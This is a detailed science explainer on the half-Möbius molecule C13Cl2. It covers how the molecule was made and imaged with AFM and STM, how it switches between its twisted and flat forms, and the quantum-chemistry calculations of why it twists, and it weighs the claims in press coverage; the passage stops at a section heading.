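Rončević and colleagues also argue from the geometry. Without an electronic effect that favors a twist, both arcs could lie flat, since nothing else would move the atoms out of the plane. They therefore take the singlet's twisted shape as a sign of its electronic structure. They also calculate the Dyson orbital, which describes where an added electron goes, and find that it is helical. The Dyson orbital is good evidence because it corresponds to a process that a microscope can probe, and redrawing the axes does not change it. In their view, its shape means that the singlet's π orbitals can't be separated into an in-plane set and an out-of-plane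 set.

That is a reasonable answer to the objection that the twist is only a matter of notation, but it does not establish a quarter turn per lap. Helical orbitals in such chains come in pairs, and according to *Properties and applications of [n]cumulenes*, the two members of a pair have nearly the same energy and opposite handedness. The winding of one orbital therefore does not determine the handedness of the whole π system. A half-Möbius ring also requires the two segments to join up past carbons 1 and 7, and in the preprint Rončević and colleagues introduce the combined 90-degree basis with the words "We thus conjecture". Whether to count the twist this way is also disputed. Rzepa asked whether the coiling of the ring might hide the rest of an ordinary Möbius twist. Wang and colleagues object on related grounds, using a theorem that, to their knowledge, nobody has extended to ribbons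 with four edges.

The paper's abstract also changed on this point. In the 2025 version, "the π-orbital basis of the singlets" twists by 90 degrees. The published version refers instead to "a π-orbital basis" and calls the existence of one that twists by 90 degrees "consistent with" a half-Möbius topology. Without evidence from the molecule itself, the mathematics can't support a much stronger claim.

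## Building and imaging the molecule

In Gizmodo's *Chemists Create Wacky ‘Half-Möbius’ Molecule, Quantum Computers Prove It’s the Real Deal*, Igor Rončević recalled that the team was studying carbon rings when it also made one that still had two chlorines. They noticed that its orbitals looked unusual only when they went back to it with the microscope. To work out why, they turned to theoretical work dating as far back as 1964, the year of Heilbronner's proposal. Rončević said the main challenge was "actually realizing what we have".

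Alessandro Curioni, the director of IBM's Zurich laboratory, gives the opposite order of events. "First, we designed a molecule we thought could be created," he said in IBM's press release, and then the team built it and checked its properties with a quantum computer. The headline on the IBM Research blog also describes the molecule as "designed by IBM and researchers", which seems inconsistent with the blog's claim that nobody had even conjectured such a thing.

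Rončević's version is easier to believe. Rončević and Gross led the study, while Curioni is not one of its authors but is thanked for discussions in the 2025 preprint. The team had also used the same starting material to make cyclo[13]carbon, and stripping off its chlorines leaves a molecule with two of them at some point. Rzepa gives a similar account in *The first “half-Möbius” molecule*, in which the project was about odd-numbered carbon rings, C13Cl2 was meant to be a step on the way to one, and its asymmetry showed up in the microscope. Still, "designed" is a fair word for the starting material, which Gao made to order at Oxford.

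Harry Anderson remarked in the press release that the molecule's Lewis structure, which draws bonds as lines, shows that it is chiral. Giving every carbon four bonds requires six double bonds in a row along the six-bond segment and alternating single and triple bonds along the seven-bond segment. Like the two double bonds in allene, those six would set the two ends of the segment at right angles, which is impossible in a flat ring. But the drawing treats all the electrons as paired, so it doesn't show that a flat triplet might be more stable.

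One detail of Rončević's story doesn't fit the published record. According to Gizmodo, the team knew they weren't "hallucinating" only after they reproduced the microscope image with a quantum computer. But the July 2025 preprint contained no quantum computing. In it, Rončević and colleagues compared the image with one simulated from a conventional calculation and found "an excellent match". The quantum computer may have reassured them, but they were already confident enough to post the result.

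### From ten chlorines to two

The starting compound, decachlorofluorene (C13Cl10), is fluorene with chlorine in place of every hydrogen. Its carbon skeleton is a pentagon between two hexagons, with all thirteen carbons on the outer edge. In principle, breaking the two carbon–carbon bonds that the pentagon shares with the hexagons therefore turns the three small rings into one large one.

Rončević and colleagues heated the compound in a vacuum so that individual molecules evaporated and landed on a gold crystal colder than 10 kelvin. Islands of table salt, two atomic layers thick, covered part of the gold. (The salt is the insulator. Gold conducts, so the IBM Research blog's description of the surface as "a thin insulating layer of gold" is wrong.) The salt keeps the molecule's orbitals from blending with those of the metal, but it is thin enough for electrons to tunnel through, and the gold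 underneath carries the current that is measured.

The team then worked at 5 kelvin with a home-built instrument that can do both STM and AFM with the same tip. To remove chlorines, they placed the tip above a molecule, pulled it back by 6 to 8 ångströms and applied 4.5 to 5 volts, typically for a few hundred milliseconds. The current was only a few picoamperes, but each pulse delivered a few million electrons, each with far more energy than the electrons used for imaging. The pulses removed eight chlorines and opened the carbon skeleton into a single ring.

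The team made the molecule by removing atoms from a larger one that already contained all thirteen carbons and both remaining chlorines. The press release's statement that IBM "assembled" the molecule "atom-by-atom" is less accurate.

### Isomers that stayed flat

The pulses sometimes left different pairs of chlorines on the ring. Two chlorines can attach to different carbons of a thirteen-membered ring in six ways, and the team found three of these arrangements. One was the molecule with arcs of six and seven bonds between the chlorine-bearing carbons. The other two were flat in every image.

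The ring has thirteen bonds, so however the two chlorines divide it, one arc has an even number of bonds and the other an odd number. By the reasoning behind the half-Möbius basis, all three isomers should therefore have an arc that sets the orbitals at its ends at right angles. Because the flat isomers don't twist, such an arc can't be enough on its own to twist a ring. Rončević and colleagues think that having two arcs of similar length also helps C13Cl2 to twist.

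The researchers take the flat shape of the other two isomers as a sign that their ground states are triplets. They also have electronic evidence for only one of the two, in which the shorter arc has an even number of bonds. An STM image of it taken at 1.4 volts, which adds electrons to the molecule, looks much like one taken at −1.8 volts, which removes them. A half-filled orbital would explain this, since it can either lose an electron or accept one.

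The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The team imaged one flat isomer on a single layer of salt instead of two, and the other near stray chlorine atoms, which can make C13Cl2 itself lie flat. But the second isomer came from a molecule they had already imaged in its twisted forms. After voltage pulses moved its chlorines to different carbons, the team saw it only flat.

### How AFM shows a molecule's shape

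The tip of an AFM sits on a small quartz sensor that vibrates at a steady frequency. In these experiments, the amplitude was 0.5 ångströms, less than half the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A force between the tip and the molecule changes the frequency slightly. For such small vibrations,

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{f_0}{2k}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}$$

where $f_0$ is the undisturbed frequency, $k$ is the stiffness of the sensor, $F$ is the vertical force on the tip (positive if it pushes upwards) and $z$ is the height of the tip. What the microscope measures is therefore how quickly the force changes with height.

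When the tip is further from the molecule, weak attraction dominates and lowers the frequency, which makes the image dark. At close range, the electrons of the tip and the molecule overlap and repel each other. Over atoms and bonds, this repulsion raises the frequency, so they show up as bright lines. To get this close without disturbing the molecule, microscopists first pick up a single carbon monoxide (CO) molecule with the tip, with its oxygen atom pointing down. Gross and colleagues at IBM used this technique in 2009 to image the chemical structure of a molecule.

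When the tip scans at constant height, the parts of a molecule that stick up are closer to it and look brighter. A buckled molecule therefore has an uneven outline, unlike a flat one lying parallel to the surface. The team took images at several heights, starting where atomic detail first appears and then moving a few tenths of an ångström closer.

The CO molecule can also cause errors, because it can bend sideways as it passes over an atom. This sharpens the lines but shifts them, and it can make bonds appear where there are none. The team had to rule out one such false bond. When C13Cl2 lay next to the edge of a third layer of salt, a chlorine at the edge looked attached to the molecule. After they moved the molecule away, a new image showed the chlorine still at the edge, so it belonged to the salt.

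### The two twisted forms

On clean salt, with no defects or stray atoms nearby, C13Cl2 gave a lopsided image. Some parts of the ring were bright and others dark, and one chlorine was higher than the other. After the molecule switched form under a higher voltage, further images showed the mirror image of this pattern. Rončević and colleagues identify the two patterns as the M and P forms.

The ring's orbitals twist by 90 degrees, but its atoms twist much less. The atoms' twist pushes one chlorine up and the other down. Live Science's *A new twist on matter* reports these directions correctly but mistakenly gives 90 degrees as the twist of the ring of atoms.

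The team checked their reading of the images in two ways. They first simulated AFM images from a calculated structure of the molecule on salt. Their program, the Probe-Particle Model, treats the CO on the tip as a particle on a spring and calculates how it bends at each point. The simulated images had the same bright and dark regions as the real ones.

The researchers also worked out where the molecule sits on the salt. The molecule stands well above the surface, so no single tip height shows both it and the salt lattice clearly. They recorded the top and bottom strips of an image with the tip 2.6 ångströms lower than in the middle, which brought out the lattice in the strips and the molecule between them. They then extended the lattice across the whole image and read off the molecule's position and orientation. Both agreed with the calculated values for the M and P forms. This is a useful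 extra check, since a wrong structure could look roughly right in an AFM image and still settle in the wrong place.

A difference in brightness between the two chlorines is poor evidence of a twist by itself, because it also appears in a flat form of the molecule. The molecule took this form, which the team identifies as the triplet, at some sites near stray chlorine atoms. According to the calculations, the flat triplet lies at a slant on the salt, so one end is higher. The twisted forms can be distinguished by the carbon ring, whose brightness varies a great deal in them but little in the flat form.

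The images show which parts of the molecule are up and which are down, but the team didn't extract bond lengths or tilt angles from them. Rzepa points out in *The first “half-Möbius” molecule* that STM cannot supply accurate geometries, so the bond lengths had to come from calculations. The tilts of the chlorines were also calculated. The AFM evidence that the molecule is chiral is strong, but the size of the twist is a calculated value that the images don't contradict.

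### How STM maps an orbital

An STM measures the current of electrons that tunnel across the gap between the tip and the sample. Voltages are those of the sample relative to the tip, so a positive voltage draws electrons from the tip towards the gold. At low voltages, the electrons don't have enough energy to occupy any of the molecule's empty orbitals, and the image shows little more than the molecule's outline.

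When the voltage is high enough, an electron from the tip can move into an empty orbital of the molecule. The molecule is briefly a negative ion, until the electron continues through the salt into the gold. This is called a negative ion resonance. When the voltage is negative enough, an electron instead leaves the molecule for the tip, and another arrives from the gold to replace it. This is called a positive ion resonance. At the currents used here, about 0.4 picoamperes, an electron crosses every 0.4 microseconds on average, and each one leaves the molecule long before the next arrives.

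Electrons enter an orbital most easily where its density is high. As the instrument scans the molecule, it raises and lowers the tip to keep the current constant, so the record of the tip's height maps that density.

In a simple picture, the orbital on the map is the lowest empty one in the neutral molecule. But C13Cl2 is a multireference molecule, in which some orbitals are neither full nor empty, and an added electron also disturbs the others. The Dyson orbital takes both facts into account by comparing the full wave functions before and after. Rončević and colleagues write it as

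$$\psi_{\text{Dyson}}(\mathbf r) = \sum_\mu d_\mu\,\phi_\mu(\mathbf r), \qquad d_\mu = \langle a_\mu^\dagger \Psi_{\text{neutral}} \,|\, \Psi_{\text{anion}}\rangle$$

Here $\phi_\mu$ is one of the molecule's ordinary orbitals, and $a_\mu^\dagger$ adds an electron to it. The coefficient $d_\mu$ measures how closely the neutral molecule with an extra electron in that orbital resembles the real negative ion. The orbitals that give a close resemblance contribute most to the Dyson orbital. When an electron is removed instead of added, the comparison is with the positive ion.

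For an idealised tip whose own orbital is a sphere, the current is proportional to the density of the Dyson orbital at the centre of that sphere:

$$I(\mathbf r) \propto |\psi_{\text{Dyson}}(\mathbf r)|^2$$

This is why Piccinelli and colleagues describe the Dyson orbital as corresponding directly to STM imaging. Most other quantities in an electronic structure calculation are harder to compare with an image.

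The image is still partial because the current drops quickly with distance. In the team's simulations, the tip's wave function falls by a factor of $e$ for every ångström and the current by a factor of about seven, so lobes that rise above the ring dominate the image and orbitals in the plane of the ring barely show. The simulations also assume a spherical tip orbital, although the real tip carried a CO molecule. Current can also flow through that molecule's p orbitals, which respond to how steeply the density changes from place to place. A simulated image can therefore show the overall shape of an orbital correctly but get finer details wrong.

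### The images at 1.0 and −0.54 volts

It was hard to find a voltage that reached the empty orbital without disturbing the molecule. C13Cl2 takes up an extra electron at about 1.0 volt, but on clean salt it starts to switch between its forms at about 0.21 volts, and at higher voltages it switches faster than the microscope can record.

Stray chlorine atoms on the salt provided a way around this. They change the energy of nearby sites, which can stabilize a form that would normally switch or decay. Most such sites were not good enough, and at several the molecule still switched or moved above 0.25 volts. But next to a group of three chlorine atoms, the M form held still at 1.0 volt long enough to be imaged.

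That image is the main experimental evidence for helical orbitals. The calculated Dyson orbital has two lobes above the ring in the middle of the seven-bond segment, and a twisted pattern along the six-bond segment. Rončević and colleagues used this orbital to simulate an STM image that closely resembles the measured one. Scientific American called the measured image a "hazy cloud", and readers do need the simulation to interpret it.

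The team obtained the contrasting image at the edge of a third layer of salt, where the triplet was stable and lay parallel to the surface. The image, taken at −0.54 volts with electrons leaving the molecule, showed an untwisted density above the ring. A simulation for the flat triplet matched this image too. When the team moved the same molecule away from the edge, it took the P form, so the untwisted image did not come from a different isomer.

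The two images differ in the electron process as well as the shape of the molecule. The singlet image shows where an electron goes when it enters the molecule, and the triplet image shows where one comes from when it leaves. The triplet also has two half-filled orbitals, but the one in the plane of the ring is nearly invisible to the STM, so the triplet image comes almost entirely from the one above the plane. Adding electrons to both forms, or removing them from both, would have made the comparison cleaner. The team simulated all four cases, but the measured orbital images of C13Cl2 cover only one for each form. They also took the twisted image only with the M form. A mirror-image picture of the P form would have been a good test, though the AFM images already show that M and P are mirror images of each other.

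### Density without signs

An orbital's density is its square, which does not keep the sign, so an orbital $\psi$ and its opposite $-\psi$ give exactly the same STM image. The half-Möbius claim is that the orbital basis comes back with its sign reversed after two laps of the ring. Images of this kind cannot show that reversal at any resolution.

The orbital's signs come from calculations. The team calculates an orbital, signs included, squares it, and compares the result with the image. If the two match and no other plausible orbital would give the same density, it is reasonable to accept the calculated signs too. This comparison is good evidence for a helical orbital. Going from one helical orbital to a half-Möbius basis for the whole ring takes a further step, for which Rončević and colleagues use their tight-binding model.

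The preprint compares four versions of that model, in which the two π systems swap roles in one segment, the other, both or neither. The half-Möbius version, with a swap only in the six-bond segment, matched the Dyson orbital best. The versions give different orbitals because they assume different couplings between atoms, so the comparison tests something physical.

This comparison is a weak test of the ring as a whole, though. The paper reports that the model and the Dyson orbital disagree at carbons 1 and 7, where the segments have to join, because the model leaves out the chlorines. The paper also notes that the chosen orbital is roughly a combination of the seven-bond half of one rejected version and the six-bond half of another. So the agreement mostly shows that the model describes each segment well on its own.

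Scientific American goes further, reporting that when the researchers compared the measured image with simulations of a twisted and an untwisted version of the molecule, "it became clear that the molecule was indeed a half-Möbius". A comparison with only those two candidates can show that the orbital is twisted, but can't distinguish a half-Möbius ring from one twisted in some other way.

The image also shows only one orbital, which none of the neutral molecule's 24 π electrons fully occupies. The team again has to rely on the calculation to learn how those electrons are arranged. The calculation is more trustworthy because it correctly predicted the part that the microscope can image.

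### One molecule at a time

The team has studied C13Cl2 only as single molecules on a cold surface, and there is no obvious way to make it in bulk. Gross told Scientific American, "We made this freakish molecule in these very special conditions," and added that such molecules would never be stable in nature.

This rules out most of the methods chemists normally use to answer questions about an unusual ring. X-ray crystallography could measure the molecule's bond lengths and twist, but it requires a crystal. Nuclear magnetic resonance could detect a ring current, and so show whether the molecule is aromatic, but it requires an enormous number of identical molecules. The salt and the stray chlorine atoms also affect which form is stable. The calculations give almost the same twist for an isolated molecule as for one on salt, but nobody has been able to check this experimentally.

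## Switching between the left-handed, right-handed and flat forms

Switching made C13Cl2 hard to image at higher voltages, but it also let the team follow the molecule as it changed shape. If the tip stays still above one spot, the microscope records only a current, which jumps when the molecule changes form.

### Three levels of current

Rončević and colleagues held the tip at a fixed height above one point on a molecule that lay on clean salt. They set the voltage, usually to 250 millivolts, and recorded the current for 40 seconds at a time. The current jumped back and forth between three levels.

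The levels differ because a tunnelling current is very sensitive to distance, and each form of the molecule lies differently under the tip. The team chose a tip position where all three levels were easy to tell apart. Which form gives the higher current depends on that position, so M and P would swap levels if the tip were at the mirror-image point.

The team matched the high and low current levels to forms by lowering the voltage, at which point the molecule kept its form and they could take an AFM image of it. At their chosen point, the high current belonged to M and the low current to P. They couldn't do this for the middle level because the molecule never stayed there once the voltage was low, so they assigned it to the flat triplet on less direct evidence.

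### From minutes to milliseconds

A series of STM images by Rončević and colleagues, all at a current of 0.4 picoamperes, shows how quickly the switching speeds up with voltage:

| Voltage | Switching between forms |
|---|---|
| Below 200 mV | Generally none |
| 210 mV | One event in minutes, about the time an image takes |
| 230 mV | A few events per image |
| 260 to 310 mV | Faster than one line of the image (seconds) |
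| 400 mV | Faster than one pixel (about 10 milliseconds) |

At 5 kelvin, thermal energy is about 0.0004 electronvolts (eV), far too little to flip the molecule. The switching began at a similar voltage when the team reversed the polarity, which suggests that the energy of the electrons matters more than their direction. The molecule probably does not switch by taking up an extra electron, since that requires about 1.0 volt.

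The team also swept the voltage from 360 to −360 millivolts and back in one minute. Whenever the voltage dropped below the threshold, the molecule randomly got stuck as either M or P. The middle level never appeared between −210 and 210 millivolts. This makes sense if the middle state lasts only about 0.1 seconds, because the voltage changes by 2.4 millivolts in that time.

Above 320 millivolts, the jumps were too fast for the instrument to separate. The current there matched the middle level extrapolated from lower voltages, so the molecule was probably in the middle state most of the time. This fits the measurements between 280 and 320 millivolts, where the middle state had the longest lifetime of the three. As the voltage rises, the middle state's lifetime changes little, but tunnelling electrons knock the molecule out of the M and P forms more quickly.

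### Do the electrons cause the switching?

To answer this, the team kept the voltage at 250 millivolts and varied the height of the tip by 1.25 ångströms, which changed the current roughly tenfold. For each level, they worked out the average lifetime $\tau$ and plotted the rate of leaving that level, $1/\tau$, against the current $I$ on logarithmic axes. If

$$\frac{1}{\tau} \propto I^k$$

the points lie on a straight line with slope $k$.

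If each electron has a small chance of triggering a switch, doubling the current doubles the rate, and $k = 1$. If a switch takes two electrons, the second must arrive before the energy from the first has dissipated. The chance of that is also proportional to the current, so the rate grows as $I^2$ and $k = 2$. If the state decays spontaneously, the rate doesn't depend on the current, and $k = 0$.

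Rončević and colleagues measured slopes of 1.4 for M, 1.5 for P and 0.2 for the middle level. At ten times the current, the molecule therefore leaves M about 25 times as fast, P about 32 times as fast and the middle level only 1.6 times as fast.

The slopes for M and P show that tunnelling electrons cause those transitions. The slopes lie between 1 and 2, so some events may take one electron and others two. The team suggests that events with several electrons matter more near the threshold and single-electron events dominate as the voltage rises. The slopes were measured at only one voltage, so they can't confirm this. Repeating the measurement at 300 millivolts would test the suggestion, which predicts a slope closer to 1.

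In either case, very few of the electrons passing through the molecule cause a switch. A current of one picoampere is about six million electrons per second. Near 280 millivolts, where M and P last about as long as the middle state, roughly half a million electrons pass through for every switch.

The slope of 0.2 implies that the middle state mostly decays on its own. The small remaining effect could come from the electrons or from the tip's electric field, which also changes slightly with height. The lifetime of roughly 0.1 seconds is for the greatest tip height, where the disturbance was smallest, and the state might last longer without the tip.

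### The proposed pathway

According to Rončević and colleagues, a molecule that starts as M absorbs energy from one or more tunnelling electrons and becomes the triplet, which is flat. The triplet lasts for a while because an electron has to reverse its spin before the molecule can become a singlet again, and such changes are usually slow. The singlet is still flat at first, but this shape is unstable, and the molecule quickly twists into either P, the form with the opposite handedness, or M again.

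The flat singlet is the same whether it came from M or from P, so it should turn into each about equally often unless the tip or the surface favours one. Nearly every change from M to P should pass through the middle level. If visits to that level last 0.1 seconds on average, only about one in a hundred would be shorter than a millisecond, the time step the team used to analyse the current. Counting direct jumps between the high and low levels would therefore be a simple test of the pathway. The published analysis gives the lifetime of each level, but not how often each kind of jump occurred.

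The measured threshold agrees only loosely with the calculated energies. The team's calculations put the triplet 0.44 eV above the twisted singlet, but one electron at the threshold can give the molecule at most 0.21 eV, less than half of that. Two electrons at 250 millivolts would have enough energy, but if every event needed two, the slopes should be close to 2. Rončević and colleagues say that the threshold agrees "reasonably well" with a calculated gap of a few tenths of an electronvolt, which is fair as an order-of-magnitude comparison. Wang and colleagues calculate a larger gap for the twisted structure, 81 kilojoules per mole (0.84 eV), which makes the mismatch worse, although the triplet could lower its energy by flattening.

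The molecule can also pass directly from M to P through the flat singlet, without becoming a triplet. Wang and colleagues find that the flat singlet is the transition state between the two forms, the highest point on the lowest-energy path from one to the other. In their coupled-cluster calculation with the most complete treatment of electron correlation, it lies 20.1 kilojoules per mole above the twisted forms, or 0.21 eV, which is the same as the threshold energy. The exact match must be partly luck, because three of their other methods gave between 0.25 and 0.53 eV, and in a fourth the flat form was more stable than the twisted ones. But Rončević and colleagues' figure for this barrier, 0.26 eV, is also well below their figure for the triplet.

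So a single electron could plausibly flip the molecule directly at voltages where it couldn't produce a triplet, and both routes might operate at once. But the direct route can't explain the middle level, because a transition state has a negligible lifetime and the middle state lasts for a tenth of a second.

### Is the middle level really the triplet?

This is the least certain part of the account, because a record of the current contains no direct information about spin and the team had no separate measurement of it.

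Rončević and colleagues checked whether the middle level might be a charged molecule. They swept the voltage while recording the frequency of the AFM sensor, which traces a parabola because of the electrical attraction between tip and sample. If the molecule gained or lost an electron, the parabola would move sideways. The parabolas for the three forms differed only in height, so the team concluded that all three had the same charge.

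The team also took an AFM image at 340 millivolts, where the molecule should be in the middle state most of the time. The molecule was switching too fast for the microscope to follow, so the image is a blend of several positions, with faint sharp lines and chlorine atoms that appear in more than one place. The image looks compatible with a flat triplet in the positions that the calculations predict. But according to the supplement, such images are hard to simulate and interpret, so this is weak support.

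One would also expect four current levels instead of three. According to the calculations, a flat triplet can lie on the salt in two mirror-image ways. M and P give different currents mainly because they lie differently under the tip, so the triplet's two positions should give different currents too. Rončević and colleagues suggest that the tip may favour one of the two positions, or that the molecule may hop between them too quickly to notice. Either could be right, but it is also hard to rule out, from the currents alone, that the middle level comes from a twisted molecule that has shifted to another position on the salt.

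The flat molecules that the team imaged near defects, such as stray chlorine atoms, are better evidence that a flat form exists. The team moved one molecule through a series of these sites and found it flat, then M, then P, then flat again, so it can switch between all three shapes without damage. The orbital image from the salt edge also matches the calculated triplet, and a flat singlet should not survive long enough to image.

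This flat form may not be the same state as the middle level on clean salt. The flat form at the defects lasts at least as long as it takes to record an image, while the middle level lasts about a tenth of a second. Rončević and colleagues think electric fields from nearby ions stabilise the flat form at the defects. To make the triplet the most stable state, those fields would have to overcome a calculated gap of 0.44 eV, and the team's model of the salt had no defects. Perhaps the fields only slow the decay. The triplet is still the best candidate for the middle level, since it would explain both the slow decay and the weak influence of the current. Measuring the middle level's spin would provide much stronger evidence than another image.

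### What "switchable topology" means

The paper's abstract describes the experiment as "reversible switching of the topology". Switching from M to P reverses the direction of the quarter turn in the proposed orbital basis, but both forms are half-Möbius. The kind of topology changes only when the molecule switches to or from the triplet, whose basis has no twist.

No bonds break or form in any of these changes. Rončević and colleagues attribute the twist to the electrons and the small influence of the two chlorines, not to the molecule's skeleton, which is why so little energy can change it. A chemist who rejects the half-Möbius label could describe the same experiment as a chiral molecule switching between its mirror images through a flat excited state. The current measurements support both descriptions equally well.

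The idea of switching a molecule's topology dates back to at least 2010, when Stępień and two co-authors published *Three-level topology switching in a molecular Möbius band*, which Rončević and colleagues cite. The half-Möbius forms are new, as is switching a single molecule's topology with a microscope tip.

The researchers also write that the switching can happen "on demand", and Live Science reported that the team could "freely interconvert" the two mirror images. They can start and stop the switching, but they can't use the voltage to choose which form results. To get the P form, they would have to wait for the current to reach the right level and then lower the voltage, or keep trying until an image showed the right form. On clean salt, they can't store the triplet, because it decays as soon as they stop exciting the molecule.

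### How close are the uses?

In IBM's press release (2026), Rončević compared the work with spintronics, which uses the spin of electrons and transformed data storage, and said that "topology can also serve as a switchable degree of freedom". The comparison is a big stretch for now, because hard drives work at room temperature, while C13Cl2 needs extreme cold and a microscope tip for each molecule. Reading the molecule's state below 0.2 volts doesn't disturb it, which is useful for a memory, but writing to it depends on chance.

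Rončević and colleagues mostly suggest physics experiments. They expect such molecules to respond strongly to magnetic fields, and think that currents in them might produce large magnetic fields. They also calculate that the electrons' spin and orbital motion couple the singlet and triplet relatively strongly, by 2.3 cm⁻¹ (about 0.0003 eV), and hope that this could lead to spin-momentum locking, in which an electron's direction of travel determines its spin. Their experiments did not test these ideas. They did not study the molecule in a magnetic field, and the current they measured passed through it to the gold instead of around the ring. They also envision networks of molecules with braided connections, which would require a way to join these rings.

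Rončević was more cautious with Gizmodo, saying that unusual topologies might support quantum sensors and better control of quantum technologies. He qualified his prediction that such molecules would find applications in quantum technologies with "if we are being very optimistic". The team does not yet know where C13Cl2 itself could be useful.

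## Conventional calculations of why the ring twists

The AFM images show that C13Cl2 is twisted, but not why. A flat ring would put less strain on the bond angles, and two isomers of the molecule are flat. Rončević and colleagues concluded from calculations on ordinary computers that a flat ring leaves two electrons unpaired, and that twisting lets them pair up.

### CASSCF and CASPT2

No single determinant describes the flat singlet well, so the team needed methods that don't start from one. They used the complete active space self-consistent field method (CASSCF) with 12 electrons in 12 orbitals. The program starts with a guess at the orbitals and finds the best weights for all 853,776 determinants. It then adjusts the orbitals to lower the energy, recalculates the weights, and repeats both steps until the energy stops falling.

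CASSCF handles electrons that have a real choice between orbitals, but it leaves out most of the smaller ways in which electrons avoid one another. CASPT2 adds these as a correction to the energy, using second-order perturbation theory. Roughly,

$$E_2 = -\sum_k \frac{|\langle k|H|0\rangle|^2}{E_k - E_0}$$

where $|0\rangle$ is the CASSCF state, $H$ is the energy operator, and $k$ runs over arrangements of electrons that CASSCF left out. An arrangement contributes most if it couples strongly to the CASSCF state and has a similar energy.

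CASPT2 tends to underestimate the energies of excited states. *Reference Energies for Cyclobutadiene* (Monino, Boggio-Pasqua and colleagues, 2022) explains that chemists compensate with an adjustable number called the IPEA shift. Rončević and colleagues used the same value as that paper, 0.25 hartrees. The energy gap they calculated between the singlet and triplet probably depends somewhat on this choice.

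Twelve is also only half the number of π electrons in C13Cl2. In cyclobutadiene, an active space of the same size covers all four π electrons and the ring's carbon–carbon σ bonds. The team's main reason for thinking 12 electrons are enough is that the 32-electron calculation on quantum hardware gave a similar Dyson orbital.

To model the molecule on salt, the team replaced the two layers of salt with point charges at the positions of the ions. This includes the surface's electric field but not electron transfer between the molecule and the salt. That simplification seems reasonable because salt is an insulator, and leaving out the surface altogether changes the twist by less than half a degree.

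### An odd electron in each π system

In the flat triplet, 13 of the 24 π electrons are in the out-of-plane system and 11 are in the in-plane system, one for each p orbital. Both numbers are odd, so each system has one unpaired electron. The spins of these two electrons are parallel.

A singlet can usually lower its energy by putting its last two electrons in the same orbital. Rončević and colleagues point out that this is impossible with 13 electrons in one system and 11 in the other. If the two systems mix, however, they form a single system of 24 electrons, all of which can pair.

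A simplified version with two orbitals shows how this works. Call the triplet's half-filled out-of-plane orbital $a$ and its half-filled in-plane orbital $b$, and combine them:

$$h_+ = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_- = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

The proportions of $a$ and $b$ vary from atom to atom, so the direction of each combination can turn along the ring. Reflecting the orbitals in the plane of the ring reverses the sign of $a$ but not of $b$, which turns $h_+$ into $-h_-$. Since the overall sign of an orbital doesn't matter, $h_+$ and $h_-$ are mirror images, so if one is a left-handed helix, the other is right-handed.

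Two electrons can now share $h_+$. Each is half in $a$ and half in $b$, so the two original systems still contain 13 and 11 electrons on average, but no electron is left unpaired.

The counting argument doesn't rule out a flat ring, though. One electron could instead move from one π system to the other, leaving 14 and 10 electrons, or 12 and 12. These numbers are all even, so the electrons could pair without any mixing. Finding out which option has the lowest energy requires a calculation.

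### How the flat singlet becomes twisted

Rončević and colleagues calculated a singlet held in the triplet's flat shape. They describe it as a diradicaloid, meaning that two of its electrons are nearly independent even though their spins cancel. These electrons occupy its two frontier orbitals, which are approximate mirror images. The orbitals twist in opposite directions along the six-bond segment but look very similar along the seven-bond segment.

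The flat singlet is a mixture of three configurations. The largest part has one electron in each helical orbital, and the others have both electrons in the left-handed orbital or both in the right-handed one. In the simplified version, the largest part can be rewritten using the original orbitals:

$$\frac{h_+(1)h_-(2)+h_-(1)h_+(2)}{\sqrt2} = \frac{a(1)a(2)-b(1)b(2)}{\sqrt2}$$

Here 1 and 2 label the electrons. The right-hand side is an equal mixture of the 14-and-10 arrangement and the 12-and-12 one. Whether this state counts as open-shell or closed-shell therefore depends on the choice of orbitals, but describing it requires more than one determinant in either case.

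When the ring is flat, its left-handed and right-handed configurations are mirror images, so they must have the same energy. Tilting one chlorine up and the other down removes the mirror plane. Either the left-handed or the right-handed configuration then drops in energy and becomes the largest part of the state, while the other two configurations rise. Tilting the chlorines the opposite way favours the other handedness, so the molecule has two equally stable twisted forms, P and M.

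The calculated results for the three states are:

| State | Energy on salt | Twist (isolated) | Electrons in each frontier orbital (isolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | 0.44 eV | 1.2° | 0.95 and 0.96 |
| Singlet in the triplet's shape | 0.26 eV | 1.2° | 1.02 and 0.97 |
| Twisted singlet | 0 | 24.3° | 1.5 and 0.5 |

The singlet is 0.18 eV lower in energy than the triplet when both are flat, and twisting lowers the singlet by another 0.26 eV.

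The last column shows that the pairing is incomplete. If both electrons were in one orbital, the numbers would be 2 and 0, but they are 1.5 and 0.5. The twisted molecule still has some of the flat singlet's diradical character, so "a single π system with 24 paired electrons" is a simplification. Wang and colleagues, using other methods, find that one determinant dominates more strongly.

### The helical pseudo-Jahn–Teller effect

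Rončević and colleagues call this distortion a helical pseudo-Jahn–Teller effect. In an ordinary Jahn–Teller effect, a molecule has two electronic states of equal energy and changes shape, which separates their energies. "Pseudo" means that the states only need to be close in energy, because the change of shape mixes them and lowers the energy of the lower one. "Helical" describes the resulting shape.

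The standard model has two states and one distortion, here the amount of twist $Q$. The energy of the lower state is

$$E(Q) = \tfrac12 KQ^2 - \sqrt{\Delta^2 + F^2Q^2}$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the ring, $2\Delta$ is the gap between the two states when the ring is flat, and $F$ measures how strongly twisting mixes them. For small twists, the first term raises the energy by $KQ^2/2$ and the second lowers it by $F^2Q^2/2\Delta$. If $F^2$ is greater than $K\Delta$, the flat ring is unstable and there are two minima, at equal twists in opposite directions. If $F^2$ is smaller, the ring stays flat. A ring is more likely to twist if it is flexible and has a nearby state to mix with.

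Twisting doesn't lower the triplet's energy in this way, because the triplet has one electron in each frontier orbital. One orbital falls in energy and the other rises, so the two changes roughly cancel. In the simplified version, a triplet with one electron in $a$ and one in $b$ is the same state as one with an electron in each of $h_+$ and $h_-$, so it has no left-handed or right-handed part for a twist to favour. The tight-binding model also gave a flat ring when each frontier orbital had one electron.

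The twist hardly affects the bond lengths, which differ by less than 0.02 ångströms between the calculated singlet and triplet on salt. In the seven-bond segment, long and short bonds differ by 0.12 ångströms on average in both states. Rončević and colleagues note that this is similar to the alternation in even-numbered carbon rings, such as the 16-carbon ring in *On-surface synthesis of a doubly anti-aromatic carbon allotrope*. The alternation fits the singlet's Lewis structure, but the calculations also give some alternation in the six-bond segment, where that structure has only double bonds.

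### The comparison with cyclobutadiene

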